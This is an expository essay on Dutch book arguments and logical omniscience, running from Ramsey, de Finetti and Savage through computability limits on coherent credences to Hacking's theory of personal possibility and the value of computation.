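# Logical omniscience and Dutch book arguments: coherence for reasoners with limited computing power

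## What does a Dutch book argument demand of beliefs about logic?

A Dutch book argument uses bets to show that some degrees of belief are irrational. If the bets a person regards as fair include a set that would lose them money however things turned out, their degrees of belief are faulty. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, sketched the argument in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, worked it out in the 1930s. It is now the most famous defence of probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

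One law of probability is that every logical truth has probability 1, so a person who obeys the laws is certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved or written down. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. No human is logically omniscient, and since the 1960s philosophers, statisticians and later computer scientists have argued over how to deal with that.

### Prices and books

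A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is that a sentence is true. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, for example, Hájek is more confident that a coin will land heads than that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, and more confident still that 2 + 2 = 4. Writers on Dutch books give this number a definite meaning by treating it as a betting price. An agent with credence 0.7 in a sentence will pay up to 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and she will sell the same bet for 0.70 or more.

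Real people do not always bet this way. Someone who is a dollar short of the bus fare may gamble for it at poor odds without being any more confident of winning. A person may also like each of two bets separately but dislike the pair. Hájek discusses both problems at length. The usual remedy is to imagine an agent who values every dollar equally and values a set of bets at the sum of what she thinks each is worth.

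The bookmaker is the person or program who chooses which bets to offer the agent and which side of each to take. The agent posts the odds, in the form of her credences, whereas at a racetrack the bookmaker posts them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's credences, that together lose her money however things turn out. The origin of the name is uncertain. One story involves shrewd Dutch merchants of the 17th century, but Hájek considers it speculative. The phrase was in print by 1955.

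The simplest Dutch book needs only one bet. Take a tautology, a sentence that is true just because of how words like "or" and "not" work, such as "Either it will rain tomorrow or it will not." Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in this sentence, so she sells a bookmaker a bet for 0.70 that pays 1 if it is true. The sentence is true whether or not it rains, so she pays out 1 and loses 0.30. At any price below 1, she loses the difference between the price and 1.

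A more elaborate book uses two sentences. Let *e* be "It will rain on both Saturday and Sunday" and let *h* be "It will rain on Saturday." *e* entails *h*, meaning *h* cannot be false if *e* is true. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in *e* and only 0.4 in *h*. The bookmaker sells her a bet on *e* for 0.60 and buys a bet on *h* from her for 0.40, so she starts 0.20 down. There are three possible cases.

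| Weekend | She collects on *e* | She pays out on *h* | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Rain on Saturday only | 0 | 1 | −1.20 |
| No rain on Saturday | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

She may never meet such a bookmaker, and if she does she can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also objects that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give her a sure gain. For these reasons many philosophers no longer treat the Dutch book as a warning about money. On a reading that goes back to Ramsey, it reveals an inconsistency in how the agent values things. In the weekend example, she puts a higher price on a bet that wins in fewer circumstances.

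### De Finetti's theorem

Credences are coherent when they are open to no Dutch book. The term comes from de Finetti's *Foresight* (1992), the English translation of his 1937 paper. De Finetti's theorem gives an exact test of coherence for any finite list of sentences. The test represents each possible case as a row of numbers, with a 1 for every sentence that is true in that case and a 0 for every sentence that is false. The agent's credences are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of those rows, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These weights form a probability distribution over the possible cases, so credences are coherent exactly when they agree with some such distribution.

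For the weekend sentences, the rows (*e*, *h*) are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With weights *a*, *b* and *c* on these rows, the average for *e* is *a* and the average for *h* is *a* + *b*. Since *b* cannot be negative, a coherent agent is at least as confident of *h* as of *e*. Credences of 0.6 in *e* and 0.4 in *h* are incoherent because they would require *b* to be −0.2.

According to the theorem, credences are open to a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent, meaning that they fit no probability distribution. The argument needs both directions, because the threat of a Dutch book is a reason to avoid incoherence only if coherent credences escape it. Hájek compares this to mortality. Everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to keep the rule, because those who keep it will die too.

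### "In every possible case"

The weekend table has three rows, although two sentences can be true or false in four combinations. It omits the case where *e* is true and *h* is false, which is logically impossible. If that case could happen, the agent would collect 1 on *e*, pay nothing on *h* and finish 0.80 ahead, so the bookmaker would no longer be guaranteed a profit. Whether the agent has noticed that *e* entails *h* makes no difference. She could hardly miss it with two sentences about rain, but the table, the prices and the loss would all be the same if *e* and *h* were formulas a page long and the shortest proof of *h* from *e* took ten thousand steps.

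Logical omniscience follows from de Finetti's theorem. A logical truth is true in every case, so its column contains only 1s, and any weighted average of 1s is 1. A coherent agent therefore has credence 1 in it. If one sentence entails another, no row has a 1 for the first and a 0 for the second, so her credence in the second is at least as high as her credence in the first. Logically equivalent sentences have identical columns, so she must give them the same credence, however different they look.

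One reason to accept this as a condition on rational belief comes from Hájek, who argues that the fault lies within the agent's own credences and that she could in principle detect it by a priori reasoning, which means by thought alone. A bookmaker who has secretly seen how a coin landed can also take the agent's money, but this is not a Dutch book, because she would have won if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who exploits a logical error, by contrast, uses only what she could have worked out for herself.

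The phrase "in principle" matters a lot here. Hájek accepts that some guaranteed losses do not show irrationality. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O. If so, a bet against this is bound to lose, but a person without the chemical evidence can rationally doubt that water is H₂O. If lacking a laboratory excuses that loss, it is not obvious why lacking a thousand years of computing time should not excuse a loss on a very long formula. Hájek responds by restricting the argument to an ideal of rationality "suitable for logically omniscient agents rather than for humans."

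Ramsey's idea of inconsistency is also less helpful for logical truths than for the weekend example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has some doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2), perhaps because she has not heard of the proof. Her system of beliefs need not contain a second price that conflicts with her credence in the theorem.

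### How much logic?

The size of the demand depends on what "logical truth" covers, and authors state the law about probability 1 in weaker and stronger forms.

The weakest form covers only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". One can check any sentence of this kind with a truth table. The formula ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p*, where the arrow means "if … then", looks doubtful to most people at first, but it is true in all four rows of its table. Each new letter doubles the number of rows, so a formula with thirty different letters needs more than a billion.

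First-order logic adds names, "all" and "some", which yield many more logical truths. One example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "if *b* has the property *F*, then something has the property *F*". Propositional logic represents this sentence only as "if *p* then *q*", which is not a tautology. An agent could therefore be certain of every tautology, have credence 0.7 in this sentence, and lose 0.30 to a bookmaker as before. To avoid all such losses, she must be certain of every truth of first-order logic.

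Even a rule that only requires a rational person to accept what follows by a single easy step, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", is very demanding, as Dogramaci (2018) explains in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. Logicians have proof systems in which every step is easy and which reach every first-order consequence of any set of premises, so a person who never failed at an easy step would end up accepting all of those consequences. Dogramaci rejects the rule because he thinks people have no duty to draw conclusions that don't interest them.

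The demand extends to arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic are not truths of logic, since logic alone allows cases in which they fail. But a coherent agent who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of every theorem that follows from them, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and "if these axioms hold, so does the theorem" is a truth of first-order logic. Dogramaci asks whether it was really irrational, before there was a proof, to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, or to be less confident of it than of the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Even a proof did not settle the matter at once, because the first version Andrew Wiles presented publicly contained an error.

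The same thing happens in set theory. The axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma look quite different, but mathematicians eventually proved them equivalent given the other usual axioms. A coherent agent certain of those other axioms would have had equal credence in all three from the start.

### A remote digit of pi

The American statistician Leonard Savage chose an example that, unlike proving Fermat's theorem, takes no ingenuity. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Anyone with enough time could calculate the digit using well-known methods. Savage observed that the theory requires this person to do so, even if the calculation costs more than the bet could pay.

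Suppose the prize for naming the digit correctly is 1 dollar and the computation costs 5 dollars. An agent with no idea of the answer has credence 0.1 in each of the ten digits, so a guess is worth 10 cents to her. Computing the digit guarantees her the prize but leaves her with a net loss of 4 dollars, so the sensible choice is to guess.

Her ten credences are incoherent, though they look reasonable because they are equal and add up to 1. The definition of π fixes the digit, so if it is 7, it is 7 in every possible case. A bookmaker who buys a bet on 7 from her for 0.10 is then certain to collect 1, and she is certain to lose 0.90. The only coherent credences in that case are 1 for the digit 7 and 0 for the other nine. She could try to reach them by picking a digit at random and becoming completely sure of it, which would give her one chance in ten of being coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia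 of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an agent knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but doesn't know which. A credence of 0.5 is certain to expose the agent to a Dutch book, while 0 or 1 might not, yet 0.5 seems to reflect the agent's evidence better.

Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The natural way to allow for it is to treat the computation as something the agent can buy and ask what it is worth to her. It is worth up to 0.90 if her credences are 0.1, but those credences are incoherent. If her credences are coherent, she is already certain of the digit and the computation is worth nothing. So the theory as it stands has no room for an agent who sensibly pays to find out what follows from what she knows. The philosopher Ian Hacking noted in a reply to Savage that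 the problem is entirely general, affecting logical consequence as much as logical truth.

### Where the argument can give way

Many Bayesians have kept the demand as an ideal that people approach more or less closely. This could be compared to a physicist ignoring friction. Dogramaci objects to this comparison because ignoring human limits makes the theorist's work easier without giving anyone a reason to believe the absurd results.

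Another option is to change what counts as a possible case. If an agent has not worked out that *e* entails *h*, one could put the fourth row back into her table, and credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would become coherent for her. Hacking's reply to Savage does this by tying the possible cases to what the person knows. The risk is putting back too many cases, since if every combination is possible for an agent, any credences are coherent for her.

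Another option is to leave the cases alone and limit the bookmaker. In the π example, the winning bet exists whether or not anyone can find it, but a bookmaker who has not computed the digit does not know which bet to buy. One might therefore count a loss as sure only if there is a mechanical procedure for inflicting it (a restriction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions), or only if someone could foresee it. If the agent herself must be able to foresee the loss, her even credences about the digit are safe, but they are not safe if it is enough that a bookmaker with a faster computer can foresee it.

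## Can any computer satisfy the demand?

Given enough time, a program that follows a standard method will compute Savage's remote digit of π. Time is not the only obstacle to coherence, however. Some programs can be coherent, but only if they assign probability zero to ordinary arithmetic, even when they have unlimited time.

A credence function assigns a credence to every sentence of some language. It is computable if some program can work out the credences and always finishes, however long it takes. A credence may have endless decimals, so the program only has to return a fraction within whatever margin of error it is given. π is computable by this standard, as Lopez-Wild explains in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. He likes the standard because it ignores differences in speed and memory, so a proof that no program can do something applies to every reasoner no more powerful than a computer.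 He includes himself and his readers among these reasoners.

Researchers often say that no computable agent is coherent, but this depends on how coherence is defined. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) includes certainty in every theorem of a chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and correctly states that under this definition "no computable distribution can achieve coherence." De Finetti's definition requires certainty only in the truths of logic, which is much easier for a program to achieve.

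### A coherent program

The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, "the number after", addition, multiplication and equality. Logic alone does not fix how many objects there are, so a world with a single object is logically possible. In that world, the object is 0, the number after 0 is 0 again, and every sum and product is 0.

A program can easily check whether a sentence is true in this world. "Everything has property *F*" and "something has property *F*" are both equivalent to "0 has property *F*", so the program can delete every "all" and "some". Every equation is true because both sides name the world's only object. The sentence is now a combination of truths joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", which the program works out like one row of a truth table. It gives the sentence credence 1 if the result is true and 0 if it is false.

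These credences are coherent because they match the probability distribution that assigns probability 1 to this one case. An agent who follows this program is therefore logically omniscient about first-order logic, even though she does almost no computation.

She is also certain that 0 = 1 and that 2 + 2 = 5. She will give away a bet that pays 1 if 0 and 1 are different. Everyone else knows she will have to pay, but this is not a Dutch book, because in the one-object world she pays nothing.

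Her example shows that a program can give every logical truth credence 1 without being able to tell which sentences are logical truths, as long as it also gives credence 1 to plenty of other sentences. This exposes a gap in the obvious argument that coherence is uncomputable. That argument starts from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell which first-order sentences are logical truths, and infers that no program can give them all credence 1.

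A coherent program can be less dogmatic than this. It can search any world with finitely many objects from end to end, so it can spread its weight over many such worlds. For example, it could put half its weight on worlds with one object, a quarter on worlds with two, an eighth on worlds with three and so on, and treat all worlds of the same size equally. Its credence in 0 = 1 would then be 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + …, or about 0.69. The program can compute any credence as accurately as required by adding up enough terms. However, there are infinitely many whole numbers, and the program gives credence 0 to every sentence that is true only in worlds with infinitely many objects.

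### Robinson arithmetic

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a weak theory of the whole numbers with seven axioms. According to the first three, 0 is not the successor of any number (the next number), different numbers have different successors, and every number except 0 is the successor of some number. The other four are equations that define addition and multiplication. Q leaves out induction, which Peano arithmetic includes.

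Q proves a sentence if the sentence follows from the axioms, and refutes it if its negation follows. It proves 2 + 2 = 4 and refutes 2 + 2 = 5, but it neither proves nor refutes the general law that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*. Q has only seven axioms, so joining them with "and" gives a single sentence that an agent can have a credence in.

Both of the programs above give Q credence 0, because its axioms are true only in infinite worlds. In fact, every computable coherent credence function gives Q credence 0. For agents whose credences are all 0 or 1, this follows from a fact about Q that Visser's *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) calls a "wonderful property". Any theory compatible with Q is undecidable, so no program can determine whether any given sentence follows from it. The sentences to which such an agent gives credence 1 make up a theory. If her credences are computable, a program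 can determine whether any given sentence belongs to that theory, so the theory must be incompatible with Q, and she must give Q credence 0.

That leaves agents who are unsure about Q. Suppose a computable, coherent agent has credence 0.2 in Q. (Any other positive credence would work, with the margins below adjusted.) For any sentence *A*, consider her credence in "Q and *A*".

- If Q proves *A*, then "Q and *A*" is true in exactly the same cases as Q, so her credence in it is 0.2. Her credence in *A* conditional on Q is 0.2 divided by 0.2, which is 1.
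- If Q refutes *A*, then "Q and *A*" is true in no case, so her credence in it is 0. Her credence in *A* conditional on Q is also 0.

A program could therefore compute her credence in "Q and *A*" to within 0.05, then output "yes" if the result is above 0.1 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every sentence that Q proves and "no" for every sentence that Q refutes. For sentences that Q neither proves nor refutes, it would also output "yes" or "no", and it doesn't matter which.

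No program can do this. Two sets of sentences are computably inseparable, or recursively inseparable, if no computable set contains all of one and none of the other (Cheng 2022, *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*). The theorems of Q and the sentences Q refutes are inseparable. *Pour-El's Landscape* (Kurahashi and Visser 2023) traces this result to Raymond Smullyan's 1958 work, which covers an even weaker theory called R. The same holds for every consistent extension of R whose theorems a program can list (Cheng 2022), including Peano arithmetic.

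### Why no program can separate them

*Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (Kirst and Peters, 2023) gives a short, computer-checked proof based on ideas of the logician Stephen Kleene. The proof begins with programs instead of sentences. A program is text, so it can take its own text as input. Some programs will then output 1, some will output 0, and others will output something else or run forever.

Suppose there were a separator, a program that always finishes with a "yes" or "no", returning "yes" for every program that outputs 1 when run on its own text and "no" for every program that outputs 0. One could then write a program *D* that runs the separator on its input and outputs 0 if the separator returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". If the separator returns "yes" for *D*, then *D* outputs 0 when run on its own text, so the separator should have returned "no". If it returns "no", then *D*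 outputs 1, so it should have returned "yes". Therefore no separator exists.

Q is strong enough to check any finite calculation, including any finished run of a program. One can mechanically translate each program into a sentence that means, roughly, "this program outputs 1 when given its own text." Q proves the sentence if the program outputs 1 and refutes it if the program outputs 0. Anyone who could separate the sentences Q proves from those it refutes could therefore also separate the programs that output 1 on their own text from those that output 0.

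A bookmaker can turn this proof into a Dutch book. The separator is the yes-or-no test based on the agent's credences. The bookmaker builds *D* from this test, then runs the test on *A*, the sentence that corresponds to *D*.

If the answer is "yes", the agent's credence in "Q and *A*" is more than 0.05. But *D* then outputs 0, so Q refutes *A* and "Q and *A*" is a contradiction. The bookmaker sells her a bet on "Q and *A*" for more than 0.05 and never has to pay out.

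If the answer is "no", her credence in "Q and *A*" is at most 0.15. *D* then outputs 1, so Q proves *A*, and "Q and *A*" is true whenever Q is. The bookmaker sells her a bet on Q for 0.20 and buys a bet on "Q and *A*" from her for at most 0.15. The payouts cancel, and she loses at least 0.05.

So this loss is sure even by a standard that requires a mechanical procedure for inflicting it. The bookmaker needs a copy of the agent's program and the time to run it. The agent could correct the price that led to the loss, but she would then be following a different program, and a bookmaker could build a new *D* from that one.

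A computable agent must therefore be either incoherent or certain that at least one of Q's seven axioms is false. If she assigns even a one-in-a-million chance that all seven are true, she is incoherent.

### Probabilities for a scientific language

Hilary Putnam came to a similar problem from the philosophy of science. He wanted a logic of evidence that would assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses. Its language would have to be able to state those hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities would have to be accessible, ideally computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far one can satisfy both requirements.

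They start from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. In it, the symbols of arithmetic have their ordinary meaning in every possible case, and only the empirical facts vary. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. The framework also includes the Gaifman condition, under which the probability that some number has a property *F* equals the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to *n* has it.

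The Gaifman condition holds automatically if every possible case contains only the ordinary numbers. But the axioms of Peano arithmetic also allow cases with extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. An agent who gives such cases some credence can violate the condition by being certain that 0 lacks *F*, that 1 lacks *F*, and so on for every ordinary number, while still giving some credence to "something has *F*".

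Mercier and colleagues prove that if credences satisfy the condition and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic credence 1, they collapse into truth: every true sentence of arithmetic gets credence 1 and every false one gets 0. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how this happens. For any particular choice of *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, a calculation confirms that it is not a counterexample. The agent's credence that there is a counterexample among the first thousand choices is therefore 0, and so is her credence for the first million. The limit is 0 as well, so she is certain of the theorem without needing Wiles's proof. The argument then moves up to sentences with more and more layers of "every" and "some". (The published statement of this result contains a misprint. It multiplies the probabilities of two incompatible sentences where it should add them.)

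An agent like this knows far more than the truths of logic. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, so no such formula can define her credences. This is a much stronger limit than uncomputability, because arithmetical formulas can define many sets that no program can compute, such as the set of programs that eventually stop.

Gaifman and Snir were aware of this. They proposed calling a probability function definable if one can define its values for simple empirical sentences that don't contain "all" or "some", because those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that these sentences contain no arithmetic except names for numbers, so the rich language no longer makes a difference.

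Their own proposal replaces truth with provability. An agent must be certain of whatever Peano arithmetic proves, and her credence in a disjunction of sentences that it proves incompatible must equal the sum of her credences in those sentences, but the Gaifman condition no longer applies. Some such credence functions are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence's credence that eventually settles on the right value. One such program goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless it contradicts Peano arithmetic together with the sentences already accepted. Because the program can never rule out that a contradiction will turn up later, it accepts sentences provisionally and revises its verdicts if it finds one. The resulting agent is certain about everything, but averaging the credences of several such agents who start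 from different empirical assumptions gives credences between 0 and 1.

The trouble is that nobody can tell when the guesses have settled, or even whether the current guess is too high or too low. For finite beings, Mercier and colleagues write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." Garrabrant and colleagues had made a related complaint. A program could give a theorem any credence it liked until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. (The reasoner in *Logical Induction* (2016) is also fully coherent only in the limit, but it has to meet further conditions along the way.)

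Mercier and colleagues also prove that one cannot do better than this, because no program can compute such credences or even produce lower bounds that rise towards them. Lower bounds for "not *A*" would give upper bounds for *A*, so a program that produced lower bounds for both could compute the credence of *A* to any precision.

Their proof uses the credences to build a complete and consistent list of sentences that includes all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, by adding only sentences that keep the credence in the whole list above 0. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. In their conclusion they suggest a simple reason for the result, that credences giving every theorem 1 must include some means of telling which sentences are theorems. This is the same mistake as before, but the proof does not depend on it. Their result applies to agents who are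 certain of Peano arithmetic, whereas the argument from Q applies to anyone who gives its seven weak axioms any credence above 0.

### Finitely many sentences

Nobody has credences in all the sentences of arithmetic. If an agent has credences in a finite list of propositional sentences, a program can always check whether those credences are coherent by writing out the truth table and looking for weights on the rows that fit de Finetti's test. Time is again the obstacle, because the truth table for sentences with a hundred different sentence letters has about 10³⁰ rows.

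George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou studied this problem in 1988. It is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a paper that applies Dutch books to language models. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that one can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For coherence, the proof is a probability distribution. It can be short, because for ten credences it never needs to put weight on more than eleven rows. Checking those rows is quick, but finding them may be very hard.

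A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and one can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. Suppose an agent has only one credence, a credence of 1 in a very long sentence. She is coherent exactly when the sentence is true in at least one row of its truth table. Checking whether such a row exists is the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem. An efficient test for coherence would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has settled this question, known as P versus NP.

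A Dutch book does not provide a quick proof that a reasoner is incoherent. A bookmaker can easily list the bets, but checking that the reasoner loses money in every row of the truth table may require going through all the rows. Dragonevskiy points out that the check is efficient when the search is limited to books with a fixed number of bets based on recognised rules of inference.

Being coherent is much easier than checking someone else's credences. An agent who treats every letter as true is coherent, and she can work out her credence in a sentence almost as fast as she can read it. As with Q, the difficulty begins when she has to give particular premises credence 1. Suppose she could quickly produce coherent credences that did this for any consistent set of premises. One could then find a row of the truth table in which the premises are true by going through the letters one at a time.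 For each letter, one would ask for her credence in the earlier choices combined with "true" and then with "false", and keep whichever option had the higher credence. This would solve the satisfiability problem efficiently.

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a further reason to expect any test for coherence to be slow. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for sentences made of clauses like "*p* or not *q* or *r*", takes exponential time in the worst case. Since 3-SAT is a special case of checking coherence, checking coherence would take exponential time too. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim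 that every test for coherence needs exponential time. Checking coherence is still NP-complete, because the proof of that never relied on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. A method can also be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the number of letters, a sentence with 10,000 letters would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

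## Can coherence be tied to what a person actually knows?

The requirement of coherence is the same for a conclusion that takes a second to reach and one that takes 10³⁰ steps. Savage had asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted in 1988), Hacking answered by requiring people to be coherent only with what they know. He also pointed out that effort is only part of the difficulty, and distinguished three cases.

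Sometimes there is a known algorithm, a mechanical method that always gives an answer, but it takes too much computation to use. Savage's remote digit of π is an example. Sometimes an algorithm exists but the person making the decision doesn't know it, perhaps because nobody does. For a long time nobody had a method for deciding every statement about real numbers written with addition, multiplication and "less than". Tarski published one in 1948, but most people still don't know it. And sometimes no algorithm exists, as Church and Turing proved for first-order logic. A theory that only added a penalty for computing time would handle Savage's example but not the other cases.

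### Personal possibility

Savage's theory attaches probabilities to events, which are sets of possible cases. Two logically equivalent sentences describe the same event, so the theory cannot represent a person who is more confident of one than of the other. Hacking attaches credences to sentences instead. This lets him represent a person who has credence 0.9 in a short formula and 0.4 in an equivalent page-long one, and ask separately whether she is irrational.

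Hacking replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. He uses "know" in what he calls the examiner's sense. An examiner gives a student credit for what she has shown she knows, not for everything that follows from it. In this sense a person may know *p*, know "if *p* then *q*", and still not know *q*, perhaps because she has never put the two together.

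Suppose such a person has credence 1 in *p*, credence 1 in "if *p* then *q*" and credence 0.5 in *q*. A bookmaker sells her a bet on each of the first two sentences for 1 and buys a bet on *q* from her for 0.50, so she has paid a net 1.50 before the bets are settled.

| *p* | *q* | "if *p* then *q*" | She collects | She pays out | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2 | 1 | −0.50 |
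| true | false | false | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| false | true | true | 1 | 1 | −1.50 |
| false | false | true | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| true | false | true | 2 | 0 | +0.50 |

The top four rows are the ordinary truth table, and she loses in all of them. The bottom row breaks the rule for "if", but she has not noticed that, so it is personally possible for her. Because she would win in that row, the bets are not a Dutch book by Hacking's standard.

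Hacking rewrites two laws of probability to match. The usual laws give every logical truth probability 1, and they make the probability of "*A* or *B*" the sum of the probabilities of *A* and *B* whenever the two cannot both be true. In Hacking's version, as Dogramaci restates it, a person has to follow the first law only when she knows that the sentence is a logical truth, and the second only when she knows that *A* and *B* cannot both be true. Dogramaci builds his own solution on this idea and adds rules for how people should revise their credences when they learn something new about logic from a proof.

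The familiar consequences of coherence apply one at a time, as the person learns more. For example, the agent has credence 0.6 in rain on both days of the weekend and 0.4 in rain on Saturday. If she knows that a sentence and its negation exclude each other and that one of them must be true, her credence in a dry Saturday has to be 0.6. If she also knows that rain on both days excludes a dry Saturday, her credence that one or the other will happen has to be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is incoherent because no credence can be above 1. If she doesn't know any one of these facts, this argument doesn't show that she is incoherent, and she may keep her credences.

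Hacking listed six theories, running from his own "realistic personalism" up to "God's theory". One of the six is from Vickers (1965), *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability*, which treats the probability calculus as a logic of partial belief. Such a logic needs a standard of what follows from what, and a stronger standard makes more sets of credences inconsistent. The standard can be strengthened in stages by requiring people to know whatever follows by a single easy step, then whatever a truth table can show, then every truth of first-order logic.

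Hacking rejects closure conditions, which are rules that a person who knows some things must also know others. He does so because they "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge," as Skipper and Bjerring quote him in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Even a rule that covered only single easy steps would have this result, because, as Dogramaci pointed out, chains of such steps reach every first-order consequence of what the person knows.

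### A bookmaker who knows no more

Hacking has to explain what is wrong with the Dutch book argument as well as change the laws, because the argument was supposed to show that the original laws bind everyone. In his example, someone offers even odds on heads, with no reason to suspect that the coin is double-headed. A bookmaker who has looked at both sides bets on heads and cannot lose. The bookmaker wins because he knows something she does not, and her odds were reasonable given what she knew.

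Hacking concludes that a person is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than she does could be assured of winning from her. Hájek's answer to the bookmaker who has secretly seen how a coin landed was that the coin might have landed the other way. That answer helps less here, because no toss of this coin can come up tails. One could reply that the mint might have made the coin differently, but the digits of π could not have been different. Hacking's principle doesn't depend on this distinction, only on what each person knows.

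Savage's agent, with credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits, no longer counts as incoherent, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit knows more than she does. The principle still rules out some credences. If her ten credences added up to 1.2, she would be incoherent, because anyone who knew that exactly one digit was correct, as she does, could sell her all ten bets for a total of 1.20 and pay out 1.

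The principle has to concern what the bookmaker knows when he places the bets. Otherwise anyone who knew a method for computing π could guarantee a win by planning to compute the digit first. Read this way, the principle also protects computable agents who give Robinson arithmetic (Q) some credence. The bookmaker who builds the program *D* against such an agent has to run her program before he knows which bets to offer. By then he has learned whether Q proves or refutes the sentence *A*, so he knows more than she does unless she has done the same calculation.

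### Paying to think

Hacking himself raised the objection that if people are safe from anyone who knows no more than they do, they may seem to have no reason to do any logic. In the classical theory, he wrote, the Dutch book argument serves "to club a man into reasoning". He thought there might be a better way to motivate reasoning. He wanted a reason that would apply to only some calculations, and he took it from the British statistician I. J. Good's work on the value of information.

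In his example, a person earns money for correctly answering a multiplication problem in binary notation, which uses only 0 and 1. She can either guess or calculate. She expects to earn 80 cents by guessing and 2.40 dollars by calculating, before paying 25 cents for each step of the calculation. The difference is 1.60 dollars, so calculating is worthwhile only if it takes at most six steps.

| Steps needed | Cost of the steps | Calculating, after costs | Guessing |
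|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Good proved in 1967 that getting free information before a decision never lowers the expected value of that decision. Suppose a person is about to learn one of several answers. Whichever she learns, she can still choose what she would have chosen without it, so her best option is at least as good as that choice. Averaging over the answers, weighted by her current credence in each, she expects to do at least as well as by deciding now. She expects to do strictly better if she gives some credence to an answer that would lead her to a better choice. The proof assumes that her credences after learning an answer will equal her earlier credences conditional on it. When the information has a price, she should buy it if the expected improvement is greater than the price.

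The principle is older than Good's proof. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) names two forerunners, an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

In the standard theory, Good's principle cannot give anyone a reason to calculate, because a coherent agent is already certain of the result. The principle can give a reason if the possible cases are personal, because Savage's agent can then be unsure of the digit and pay a sensible amount to compute it while remaining coherent.

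Multiplication is a convenient example because the number of steps is known in advance. Where nobody knows an algorithm, or none exists, a person can only pay for a period of searching that may find nothing. The same principle applies, except that she multiplies the value of the answer by her credence that the search will succeed. If the person in the binary example thought that a search had only a 50% chance of finding the answer, and could still guess if it failed, the search would be worth 80 cents to her instead of 1.60 dollars. She should then pay for three steps but not four. For some sentences the search might never end, and Hacking notes that a bet pays only when somebody settles it.

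Savage worried that accounting for the effort of thinking might lead to paradox. To decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, a person has to compare two expected values, and this comparison is itself a calculation that takes effort. She would then have to decide whether the comparison was worth making, and so on without end.

On Hacking's theory this regress does not have to start, because a person can be coherent without having worked out anything. The regress would be unavoidable if she first had to work out the right amount of thinking. Her estimate of how much time and effort a calculation will take is a credence like any other. She may act on it as it stands, or think about it further if that seems worthwhile, but she has no guarantee that she stopped at the best point.

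### How much does the theory excuse?

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Garber agrees with Hacking about what is wrong with logical omniscience. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. (The prime is 1,000,003, and confirming that it is prime by trial division requires trying all 168 primes below 1,000.) Garber describes his own solution as close in spirit to Hacking's, but he rejects tying coherence to a person's knowledge of logic, partly because doing so leaves too little mathematical structure.

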